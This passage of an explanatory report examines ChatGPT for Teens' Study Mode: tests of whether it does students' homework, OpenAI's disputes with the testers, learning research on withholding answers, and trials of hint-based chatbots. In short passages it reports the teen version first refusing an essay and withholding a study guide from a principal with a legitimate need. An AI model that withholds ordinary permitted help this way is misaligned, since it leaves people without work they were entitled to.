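OpenAI defends the pop-up by saying it gives teenagers agency in their own learning, and it defends Study Hours similarly. Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids*, for Axios, that the company confirmed it intended teens to be able to leave Study Mode during those hours. OpenAI said it had consulted education experts and teenagers and chosen a flexible design over a hard parental lock.

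OpenAI and the institute therefore agree on most of what happens when a teen asks for homework answers, but disagree about whether it counts as a failure. The institute objects that a student with an assignment due in 15 minutes will take the shortcut, and that parents who schedule Study Hours will expect more than a default. It accepts that OpenAI's help page describes the feature accurately.

The institute recommends that OpenAI remove "Show me the answer" from Study Mode and make Study Hours binding during the times a parent has scheduled. Removing the option alone would probably have a limited effect, because a determined student could still go back to regular ChatGPT.

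OpenAI also objects to the institute's methods, mainly its test of parental alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Linking a parent's account doesn't take full effect for several hours, and OpenAI says the testers didn't wait long enough. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still sent no alerts.

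This dispute has little bearing on the homework results. The 17-year-old's account had no linked parent, and the runs with Study Mode off did not depend on any parental setting. Study Hours was evidently working on the linked account, since chats there opened in Study Mode. The institute sent OpenAI a draft before publication and made the corrections it thought were warranted. OpenAI has said in general terms that the testing doesn't reflect how its teen safeguards work in practice, but its reported objections don't include a different figure for how often ChatGPT completes an assignment.

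OpenAI has not announced that it will remove the option. In early November, about a month after the assessment came out, OpenAI again disputed the testing of parental controls in a statement to Marketplace for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), but did not mention any change to Study Mode. The only change the institute reports is that OpenAI revised a help article to tell parents about the delay after linking.

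### Smaller trials

Journalists and teachers have also tried the teen version, usually with a few prompts each. These trials are too small to show how often it withholds answers, but they cover assignments and situations that the institute's test left out.

*ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts a test by Joshua Nelken-Zitser of Business Insider. On launch day, Nelken-Zitser opened a new account for an invented 15-year-old and compared its replies with those on an adult account. Nelken-Zitser asked for an 800-word essay, due the next day, on the main themes of Arthur Miller's play *The Crucible*. The adult version wrote it, but the teen version refused until Nelken-Zitser pushed back a little. It then produced a 608-word "model essay" and encouraged the user to revise it before handing it in. Nelken-Zitser next got a 776-word essay about as detailed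 as the adult version's. On a hard algebra question from the SAT, a college admissions test, the two versions gave effectively the same solution.

OpenAI told Nelken-Zitser that the feature was only starting to roll out that day. That is a reasonable caution about a launch-day test, but the institute began its second round a week later, on accounts it knew were in the teen version, and ChatGPT still completed the work. Nelken-Zitser's essay trial also shows that the teen version can refuse at first and then comply, so a student who gave up after one refusal would not have got the essay. The institute's count of completed assignments may therefore include some that ChatGPT initially refused.

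Brian X. Chen reached a similar conclusion in October. The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026), which carries Chen's column, says the new mode includes a study tool but "still does a user's homework". It also mentions Common Sense Media's findings, so it is not wholly separate evidence.

Weldon (2026) reported in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* that Laura Yeager, a school principal in Oklahoma, had nearly the opposite experience when she asked for a study guide to John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*. ChatGPT asked her to think about the relationships among the characters and what certain events meant, instead of writing the guide. Yeager approved because she would rather students thought critically than memorised a sheet of facts.

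ChatGPT held back a study guide but would write a whole history assignment, which is odd. Students don't usually hand in study guides, and a student who has read the book and wants to revise the night before a test has a good reason to ask for one. In response to Yeager's request, ChatGPT may therefore have withheld help from someone who wasn't trying to avoid work. A single prompt can't show whether this is common. The institute's homework test would not have detected it, because that test contained only requests to complete assignments.

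Weldon also interviewed Annie, an 11th-grade student in Alabama who used Study Mode to learn Spanish. Study Mode started with basic verb forms to find out how much she knew, then moved on to harder material and gave her practice problems. She liked its encouraging tone, which made her less afraid of mistakes. But in long conversations, she noticed that the replies got shorter or stopped following the teaching style she had requested.

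Annie was describing her own instructions, not OpenAI's hidden ones, so her account doesn't show that Study Mode stops tutoring after a while. Study Mode's written instructions might still lose influence in a similar way as a conversation gets longer. Testing this would mean continuing a tutoring session for an hour, for example, and asking for the answer at several points. The institute held hour-long conversations to test crisis alerts, but its homework test started from a request to complete a file.

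Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* covers the general version of Study Mode, not the one on teen accounts. Its author found that the mode helped more when the questions were specific. On maths, it gave examples straight away, asked follow-up questions to reinforce them, and pointed out the author's mistakes. However, the author wanted to learn, and the teen version also did well with users who wanted to be taught.

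Guided help is only useful if the material is right, and Torney and Radesky found a mistake in one of OpenAI's own examples, an interactive display of the ideal gas law. The law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V is its volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. If the amount of gas and the temperature stay the same, halving the volume doubles the pressure. A student should be able to move a volume slider and see the pressure change this way. In OpenAI's example, moving the sliders did not show the correct relationships between the quantities.

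Torney and Radesky point out that a student is more likely to notice a plainly broken display than one that looks professional but gets a relationship wrong. They add that such mistakes can undermine the basic understanding that teachers build on. They had found one faulty display, at a time when OpenAI offered more than 300. The institute's later test did not measure accuracy, so Torney and Radesky's question about how often ChatGPT for Teens is only partly right remains open.

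### Teenagers on adult accounts

All of the institute's homework results come from accounts whose users had given a teenager's age. The institute also tested whether OpenAI's age prediction detects a teenager who claims to be an adult.

Testers set up several accounts with a stated age of 19 and wrote to ChatGPT as young teenagers would. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle school homework and needing rides from a parent. Eventually they said outright that they were 13.

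OpenAI never moved any of these accounts to the teen version, and ChatGPT never prompted the testers to verify their age. Yet its replies clearly used what the testers had told it. Fowler quotes one that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing". The institute worries that a parent who sees replies like this will assume the teen protections are on.

OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately uses several signals instead of relying on a user's stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, it says, users get some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The trial lasted only one week, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would never have moved the accounts. The testers' habits may also have made the prediction less accurate. They sent a thousand prompts that week, more than 140 a day across a handful of accounts,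 and real 13-year-olds probably don't use ChatGPT like that.

The trial shows that a teenager who signs up as an adult can go at least a week without the homework reminder, even after telling ChatGPT their real age. A trial of three or four weeks, with fewer prompts a day, would be a fairer test of whether the system eventually applies the teen protections. The institute has asked OpenAI to say how quickly the protections should take effect and to let families check whether they are on.

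## What learning research says about holding back answers

Counting how often a chatbot gives away answers can't show whether withholding them helps students. Psychologists were studying that question long before chatbots, mostly by comparing people who had to produce something themselves with people who could read it. People usually remember something better when they produce it themselves, provided they can manage it. Learners who can't often gain more from seeing a full solution.

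In its launch post for the teen version, OpenAI cites "research on effective learning techniques" to support Study Mode's design. It says this research shows that active retrieval and self-explanation can improve comprehension and long-term memory more than passive review.

### Recalling a text instead of rereading it

Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory, as people do with flashcards, instead of looking at it again. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 180 undergraduates learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group spent four periods reading it. Another spent three periods reading and one writing down everything they could remember. The last group read for one period and then did three of these recall tests. Nobody got feedback. Half of each group took a final test five minutes later, and the other half a week later.

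| Learning session | Average times read | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading periods, one recall test | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading period, three recall tests | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

Students who only reread the passage did best on a test five minutes later but worst on a test a week later. They were also the most confident that they would remember it, rating their chances at 4.8 out of 7 on average, against 4.0 for students who took three recall tests. A teenager who has just read a clear explanation from a chatbot may likewise feel sure they have learned it, and a quiz straight afterwards might seem to confirm this.

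The group with three tests spent longer on the passage, because each recall test lasted ten minutes and each reading period only five, but the extra time can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Roediger and Karpicke made every period seven minutes long. Students who replaced a second reading with a recall test still remembered 56% after a week, against 42% for those who read twice.

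These students could already recall about 70% of the passage on their first test, whereas a student who has never learned how to expand a bracket has no method to recall.

### Producing a word instead of reading it

People also remember a word better when they come up with it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) established this with five experiments. In one of them, 24 students went through 66 rhyming pairs on cards. Half of each student's cards showed both words, such as "save" and "cave". The others showed the first word and only the first letter of the second, so the student had to supply "cave". Over five rounds, students who had to recall the second words remembered 68% of those they had supplied and 61% of those they had read.

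Other students had to recall the first words, which were printed on every card. They remembered 53% of those on cards where they had supplied the rhyme and 51% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with a recognition test, Slamecka and Graf found that supplying a rhyme clearly helped students recognize that word later, but didn't help them recognize the printed first word.

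If schoolwork is similar, it matters which part of a problem a tutor leaves to the student. When Pisan's tutor named the exact bug, the student only had to fix it, but diagnosing it was probably more worth practising.

Supplying rhyming words is very different from doing algebra, and it was so easy that students made almost no mistakes. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extends the finding to multiplication practice, which is closer to homework.

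### Explaining the material to oneself

Self-explanation means working out why a step follows, or how a new fact fits with what the learner already knows. In a 1989 study, Chi and others asked eight college students to talk through worked physics examples. The four who did best on a later problem-solving test averaged 82% and had given about 15 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had given about three.

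Better students may simply explain more, so Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, tested whether prompting students to explain would help. They gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence textbook passage on blood circulation. Fourteen students had to explain each sentence after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice. The students who explained improved more between tests given before and after the reading. Those who gave the most explanations all ended up understanding circulation correctly, but many of the others did not.

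Chi and colleagues intended the second reading to make study time roughly equal, but explaining took 125 minutes and reading twice took 66, according to *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques* (Dunlosky, Rawson and colleagues, 2013). Some of the benefit of explaining may therefore have come from the extra hour. The paper also describes an experiment in which one group of children explained their maths problems while another solved twice as many without explaining. The two groups did about equally well on the final test.

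### The review that OpenAI cites

OpenAI probably means the review by Dunlosky and colleagues, since the linked words in the launch post match its title. The review rates ten study techniques by how reliably they help across different learners, subjects, conditions and tests.

Only practice testing and distributed practice (spreading study over time) get the top rating. Self-explanation gets a moderate rating, and rereading and highlighting get low ones. In a version for general readers, Dunlosky adds that the benefits of practice testing may last for months or years.

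The review therefore supports OpenAI's statement about retrieval well, but supports its statement about self-explanation less well. Prompts to explain have helped students from kindergarten to college, including on problems unlike the ones they practised. But almost every study tested students within minutes, and only five waited a day or longer. Dunlosky and colleagues call the durability of the effect "woefully underexplored", so in 2013 there was little evidence that self-explanation improves long-term memory.

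The ratings also don't apply directly to Study Mode, because Dunlosky and colleagues chose techniques that students can use without help. For self-explanation, they considered only general prompts, such as asking what a sentence means to the reader. They left out questions about a particular step, such as "What does the 3 multiply?", which tutors mostly ask. They noted that some of these questions work more like practice tests.

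Distributed practice requires a student to return to the same kind of problem days later, so Study Mode does not provide it just by guiding the student through one worksheet in one evening. A family could use Study Hours to encourage this, but the student would still have to choose to review old material.

The review also reports a striking result in favour of withholding explanations. Undergraduates read sentences such as "The hungry man got into the car." Some had to say why the man would do that, some were given a reason, and some only read the sentence. When later asked which man had done what, those who had come up with a reason were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 37% both for those given a reason and for those who only read the sentence.

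However, explaining why a hungry man would get into a car takes only everyday knowledge. Dunlosky and colleagues warn that asking learners to explain why a fact is true may do little for those who know little about the subject, and students who are stuck on their homework are often in that position.

### When a full solution teaches more

*The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) compared students who studied worked solutions with students who solved equivalent problems themselves. Studying the solutions took much less time, and those students then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. This worked-example effect seems to contradict the research on retrieval and generation, but the benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples.

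The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A beginner solving 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 has to remember the goal, search for a useful step and apply a rule they are unsure of, which leaves little attention for learning how such equations work in general. A worked solution removes the need to search. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* (2014) describes the evidence for worked examples as plentiful, particularly for students who know little about the subject.

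OpenAI lists encouraging active participation and "managing cognitive load" among the principles behind Study Mode's instructions. These two principles can conflict for a beginner, because an open question requires participation but may overload a student who doesn't know the relevant rule.

Worked examples can become less effective than problem solving as learners gain skill, which researchers call the expertise-reversal effect. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001), in *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, trained trade apprentices over an extended period. The apprentices did better with worked examples at first, but the advantage faded as they gained experience, and eventually those who solved problems did better. Someone who already knows the steps gains little from reading them and loses a chance to practise.

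It is hard to predict whether or when this reversal will happen. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared worked examples, examples containing mistakes, tutored problems and untutored problems. Students spent the least time and mental effort on the worked examples, but the best kind of material did not depend on how much they already knew. Worked examples also have less of an advantage over good tutoring than over unaided problem solving. In three earlier studies, students who alternated between worked examples and tutored problems learned more efficiently than students who had only tutored problems, but they did not learn more.

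### The assistance dilemma

Koedinger and Aleven used the term "assistance dilemma" for the question of when a teaching system should give or withhold information. They had worked on Cognitive Tutors, computer programs that check each step of a student's work and offer hints. Too much help lets the student avoid thinking, but without enough help the student makes mistakes and doesn't learn from them.

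Disputes over direct instruction and discovery learning are largely about how much help to give students. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page drawing on Koedinger and Aleven's work, argues that neither side will prove entirely right, because the best amount of help depends on the lesson's purpose and what the student already knows.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a student has a probability p of getting the next step right if the tutor asks for it. Let s be how much the student learns by getting it right, f how much they learn from a failed attempt, and w how much they learn from being shown the step. Asking is better than showing when

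ps + (1 − p)f > w,

which means that p has to be greater than (w − f)/(s − f), as long as s is larger than f. With made-up values of 10 for s, 6 for w and 2 for f, the tutor should ask only if the student has a better than 50% chance of success.

If a clear explanation after each failed attempt raises f to 5, asking is worthwhile whenever the student's chance of success is above 20%. So a tutor that explains after a failure can reasonably ask much more often than one that responds with another question. The calculation leaves out time and frustration, both of which favour showing the step sooner.

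Nobody has a general way to work out these values in advance, and Koedinger and Aleven regard the right balance as an open problem. The tutor also has to estimate p from what the student writes, and chatbots are still fairly poor at locating a student's mistake.

### Students who clicked through the hints

Cognitive Tutors usually gave hints in stages. The first might remind the student of a rule, the next might show how to apply it, and the last, called the bottom-out hint, gave the answer to enter. The designers hoped that students would stop as soon as they had enough help.

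In *Limitations of Student Control*, Aleven and Koedinger (2000) studied logs from a geometry tutor used in high schools and found that students tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint. When they did ask, they mostly ignored the general hints and used only the most specific ones. The students who needed help were often poor judges of when to get it and how much to take, which is a problem for any tutor that leaves those decisions to them.

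Baker and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, observed students "gaming the system", for example by clicking through hints or trying one answer after another until the program accepted one. Students who frequently did this scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after accounting for prior knowledge. No other off-task behaviour was linked nearly as strongly to poor learning. This doesn't prove that gaming caused the low scores, because students who were already struggling may have been more likely to do it.

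Students can skip to the answer more easily with ChatGPT's "Show me the answer" option than they could with a Cognitive Tutor, which made them click past several hints to get the answer to one step.

Students can still learn after seeing the answer, though. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, argued that some students skip to the last hint because they want an example to study. The researchers used the timing of students' actions to separate those who seemed to think about the answer from those who just copied it, and their measure of thoughtful use predicted how much students learned. This evidence is also correlational, but it fits the older finding by Chi and others that successful students explain worked examples to themselves.

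Aleven and Koedinger tested explanation more directly in two classroom experiments, published in 2002 as *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy*. Some students using a geometry tutor had to give a reason for each step as well as solve it. They became better at explaining their solutions and solving unfamiliar problems than students who gave no reasons.

The benefit of asking students to explain something can disappear if they can also look up the explanation. Dunlosky and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainee teachers used a computer program to compare good and bad example problems. Prompts to explain the difference helped only the trainees who couldn't open a ready-made explanation. The others probably made little effort before opening it.

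A tutor might therefore do less harm by giving students the answer than by giving them the reasoning. A student who is told that x = 11 and asked to justify each line still has to do most of the thinking, whereas a student who isn't given the 11 but has every step leading up to it explained has only some arithmetic left.

### A beginner and an advanced student

Suppose two students bring 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 to a tutor. The first has just started algebra and doesn't know what to do with the bracket. Asking this student for the first step is unlikely to help, because they have no rule to recall. A better start is a worked solution to a similar equation, such as 4(x − 1) = 3x + 6. The tutor multiplies out the bracket to get 4x − 4 = 3x + 6, subtracts 3x from both sides, adds 4 and gets x = 10.

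The tutor can then ask why the second term is −4 and not −1. If the student can explain this, the tutor can give another equation with the last step missing, then one with only the first step filled in, and then the original. If the student only repeats the rule, the tutor should explain it again with numbers. A reply that sounds right isn't enough. Dunlosky and colleagues mention ninth-graders with weak algebra skills who mostly paraphrased their work when prompted to explain it.

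The second student has solved dozens of these equations and wants to prepare for a test, so a worked solution would only repeat what they know. The tutor should let them solve the equation without hints, check the result and give them a similar one a few days later. If the student gets x = 7, the tutor can ask them to recheck the line where they removed the bracket, since a skilled student can probably find the mistake alone.

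These two students might type the same request. To treat them differently, the tutor has to ask for an attempt or use a record of earlier work.

### Three kinds of tutor

On this evidence, a tutor that always withholds the answer should work well for the advanced student but badly for the beginner, who would spend a long time guessing and learn little from each failure. The beginner should do much better if the tutor never gives the answer but readily explains rules and solves similar equations. So whether withholding works depends a good deal on what the tutor offers instead.

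Students whose tutor always gives the answer will probably turn in the best homework and often feel the most confident, but they will probably do worse on a test a week later. Advanced students should lose more than beginners because they could have practised solving the problems themselves. Beginners might even do fairly well for the first few problems if the tutor shows its steps and they study them. An answer without steps, such as "x = 11", should teach either group almost nothing.

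A tutor that adapts should do best with both beginners and students who already know something about the topic, if it judges their level correctly. Research on worked examples suggests that it should give beginners plenty of help at first and withdraw it over several problems. Study Mode tends to ask questions instead, which suit students with some knowledge but may come too early for a complete beginner.

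Adapting also gives students a new way to avoid the work. If the tutor shows more after each failure, a student can type "I don't know" until the whole solution appears, much as students clicked through hints in older software. The tutor can't always distinguish this student from one who is lost, but it can follow every solution with a new equation and no hints, which gives the lost student practice and still leaves the one who was pretending with a problem to solve.

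## Experiments comparing guided help with direct answers

Researchers have begun to test these predictions by randomly assigning some students to practise with a chatbot, then testing them without it. A few trials compare hints with direct answers. More compare a tutoring chatbot with no chatbot or with a human tutor, so they can't show whether withholding answers made the difference.

### Why practice scores and test scores can diverge

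A practice score includes the chatbot's contribution, so measuring what a student can do alone requires an unaided test. Suppose a student could solve three of ten practice problems alone and a chatbot can solve nine. Copying the chatbot's answers would raise the student's practice score from three to nine, but the student would give up ten attempts at the kind of problem that will be on the test. The student may then score lower on the test than they would have without the chatbot. With hints, the same student might solve seven problems while still doing most of the steps, and both scores could rise.

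*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a gap between homework and exam performance in a course on mathematical proofs. Students with earlier access to two AI interfaces earned higher homework scores than the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the next exam, which everyone took without AI.

Some positive findings about AI and schoolwork cover only work done with AI's help. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports an experiment with Bocconi University in which ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of more than 1,000 students' work. This result doesn't show that the students could do better work alone.

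Many of these trials report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

### The Turkish high school experiment

The most direct evidence on teenagers comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023.

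Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. Students then worked on practice problems, and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only their notes and textbook. The other two also had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, called GPT Base in one group and GPT Tutor in the other.

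*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes both prompts. GPT Base's prompt told the model to tutor the student, but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully", so GPT Base typically gave the solution to anyone who asked. GPT Tutor's prompt told the model to ask for the student's work first, offer as little information as possible, add more if the student still struggled, and never give the full solution.

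Teachers also contributed a good deal to GPT Tutor. For each problem, its prompt contained the correct solution, the mistakes students were likely to make and advice on responding to them. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps leading to it. It also included a suggestion to start with what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and advice on what to tell a student who thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3.

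The scores below are out of 100. For the two chatbots, they add the estimated effect to the average of the group without one.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same, with a margin of error from roughly three points below the textbook group to two points above it. Hints therefore avoided most of the harm, but students who had them showed no detectable gain on the exam over students with a textbook.

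Most of the harm seems to have come from copying. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and only 51% of its answers were correct. Students did worse on the practice problems that it often got wrong. Its arithmetic errors lowered their scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on the matching exam problem, so students seem mostly to have missed out on practice rather than learned wrong methods from the chatbot.

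Students misjudged how the tools affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they had not. This resembles the confidence of Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders, and it suggests that teenagers' own reports are a poor measure of whether a chatbot helps them learn.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of withholding answers, because GPT Tutor also had accurate solutions and teachers' notes to work from, which GPT Base lacked. Perhaps a chatbot that had the same notes but gave answers freely would have done less harm than GPT Base did. The analysis of errors is indirect evidence against this. The five-point exam gap between the two chatbot groups is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts it at about the edge of statistical significance,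 or somewhat beyond it because both estimates share a comparison group.

GPT-4 is also an old model. A current one would solve nearly all of these problems, so students who copied its answers would get near-perfect practice scores and have even less reason to check anything. But its explanations would be better for students who read them. It is unclear which difference would matter more on the exam.

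### The same harm with correct answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, kept wrong answers from affecting the comparison by giving OpenAI's GPT-5 the solution to each problem. Anyone using it could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. The participants were adults in the United States, recruited online, who worked on fractions for about 15 minutes. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave participants three more problems to solve alone.

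In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of those last problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. That gap is probably larger than the chatbot's real effect, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could easily pass that test. The second experiment instead excluded people who failed an unaided test at the start. The scores were then 71% and 77%, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, which is similar to the loss in the GPT Base classes.

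People who'd had the chatbot also gave up more easily in the first experiment, skipping 20% of the final problems compared with 11% for people who hadn't. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody lost money by skipping a problem or getting it wrong, so these adults had less reason to persist than a student facing an exam.

Liu and colleagues then asked participants in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot.

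| Group | Share of the group with a chatbot | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Had a chatbot, mainly wanted answers | 61% | 65% |
| Had a chatbot, wanted hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Had a chatbot, didn't use it | 12% | 89% |
| Had no chatbot | – | 77% |

Participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so these results do not establish that getting answers lowered people's scores by 11 points or that getting hints did no harm. People who ignored the chatbot (third row) worked in essentially the same way as people who never had one, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 points higher. The most likely reason is that they were more able or more motivated to begin with, although the groups' scores on the short opening test did not differ significantly. A similar difference could explain much of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked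 for answers.

In Turkey, researchers assigned hints at random, but only the hint-giving chatbot was reliably accurate. In the American experiments, every answer was accurate, but participants chose which kind of help to use. Having answers on request lowered unaided scores in both countries, so GPT-4's mistakes can't be the main reason. The evidence that hints prevent this loss comes mostly from the Turkish classes.

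### Teaching students to ask for hints

Another way to get guided help is to change what students ask the chatbot rather than the chatbot itself. Gallegos (2026) ran two randomised trials of a study assistant built for econometrics courses in Chile, reported in *Guidance Over Adoption*. According to *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, guidance made students much more likely to work with the assistant step by step instead of asking for answers, and it improved their learning. Nearly all of them already used ChatGPT and similar tools, and they did not use these tools more than before, so the gain probably came from how they used the assistant.

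A smaller study at the University of Tehran found weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) divided statistics students into groups with no chatbot, a chatbot to use freely, and the same chatbot with training on how to use it. Trained students saw slides with examples of good and bad prompts, then got weekly reminders. They followed an average of 3.2 of the six habits they had been taught, compared with 2.4 for those who used the chatbot without training. The trained students also tended to do better on unaided quizzes, though not on practice.

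Only 37 students were left for the main analysis, and the researchers had balanced the groups by hand instead of randomising them. They also moved four students to a different group based on how those students used the chatbot, so the comparison is partly between more and less diligent students.

*HelpCoach* (2026) tested software that coaches people to ask for specific help while they solve problems. In a small experiment, its users retained more knowledge than users of an ordinary chatbot. One participant said that with ChatGPT they "would have just pasted the whole code". The coaching had no significant effect on how well participants said they managed their own learning, so it may help only while the software is prompting them.

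These experiments are more like the homework reminder than Study Mode, because students can still get the answer at any time. But a reminder is a much smaller intervention than a training course, and the Chilean and Iranian studies involved university students who presumably wanted to pass the course they were taking.

### What guided help costs in time

Guided help takes longer than direct answers. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared four replies to a mistake in practice, with about 400 participants: the correct answer, a standard explanation, an explanation fitted to the person's error, and a Socratic dialogue, in which the chatbot leads the person to the correction with questions. The Socratic group spent an average of 13.3 minutes on the practice session, while the other three groups spent about seven.

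The Socratic group found the practice less burdensome and frustrating than the groups that read explanations, by 0.38 standard deviations, although the researchers had expected people to resent the extra time. The difference was larger for people who had started with low scores. This is encouraging for Study Mode because it means slower help need not feel worse. But the participants had set aside time for the session, and a teenager with homework in four subjects and a deadline may mind the extra six minutes much more.

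A trial that compares two kinds of chatbot guidance doesn't test guidance against direct answers. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) gave students the same language model, essay editor and chat window, and varied only how elaborately the chatbot questioned them about their arguments. The design is well controlled, but both groups used a chatbot instructed to tutor.

### OpenAI's evaluation of Study Mode

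In announcements in July and August 2026, OpenAI said that an early evaluation of "tools like Study Mode" had shown "promising gains in student performance", but it gave no figures. In March it had used almost the same words about an experiment that it described in more detail, so it almost certainly meant that experiment.

OpenAI randomly assigned more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics to one of two versions of Study Mode or to ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. Google's AI summaries were turned off. OpenAI does not give the students' ages. Study sessions nominally lasted 40 minutes.

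In microeconomics, students with Study Mode scored about 15% higher than those without it (for example, 69 rather than 60 out of 100). In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance. OpenAI says that technical and onboarding problems reduced the time some of these students spent studying. It counted everyone who was offered Study Mode, however little they used it, which is the right way to estimate the effect of making such a feature available.

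"Promising gains" is therefore a fair description of only half the results. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* called the results overall mixed and expressed suspicion about OpenAI's next step of developing its own system for measuring learning. OpenAI has a conflict of interest in designing both the product and the test, but its system includes established third-party tests and can use exam results where schools provide them.

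A bigger limitation is that nobody in OpenAI's experiment used regular ChatGPT, so the evaluation can't show whether the microeconomics students gained because Study Mode made them work things out or because a chatbot explains economics better than a search engine does. The experiment also included nobody below college age. OpenAI said in March that the analysis was still under way.

### Guided help in classrooms

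Google has tested Guided Learning, its own tutoring setting, on younger students. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to use Guided Learning in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and teachers set the goals, wrote starter questions and led a discussion afterwards.

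Students in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than students in ordinary lessons, on a test that an outside organisation wrote and ran. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is large because the conversion assumes that a typical year in low- and middle-income countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations.

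Guided Learning reliably withheld answers, giving a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages and asking a question to move the student along in 76.4%. Students seem to have adjusted to this. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that students sought a solution in 25% of their questions in the first week and 10% in the last. Over the four sessions in Turkey, students with GPT Tutor also became more likely to attempt a problem or ask for help instead of demanding the answer.

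The results can't be credited to the chatbot alone. The comparison classes had neither Gemini nor the lesson plans built around it, and the LearnLM team says the teachers were as essential as Gemini. The researchers gave teachers in both groups the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the results.

A World Bank trial of GPT-4 in Nigeria, by De Simone and colleagues (2025), raises the same difficulty. According to the summary in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), the gains came from combining the chatbot with teachers' guidance, structured prompts and material that followed the curriculum. Both programmes show that schools can use a chatbot well, but a student alone with Study Mode gets only the chatbot, without the rest of the programme.

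### Chatbots that helped without withholding anything

Some experiments have found benefits from chatbots that had no instructions to withhold answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. The students who used AI wrote essays that were hardly any better, but they scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided knowledge test immediately afterwards and kept that lead a week later.

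Fischer and colleagues got a similar result with 334 university students in Berlin, and also tested whether making students wait before using a chatbot helps. Everyone had 25 minutes to study a passage from an economics textbook. One group had no chatbot, another had a GPT-4-based tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before getting the tutor. The researchers had predicted that the third group would do best.

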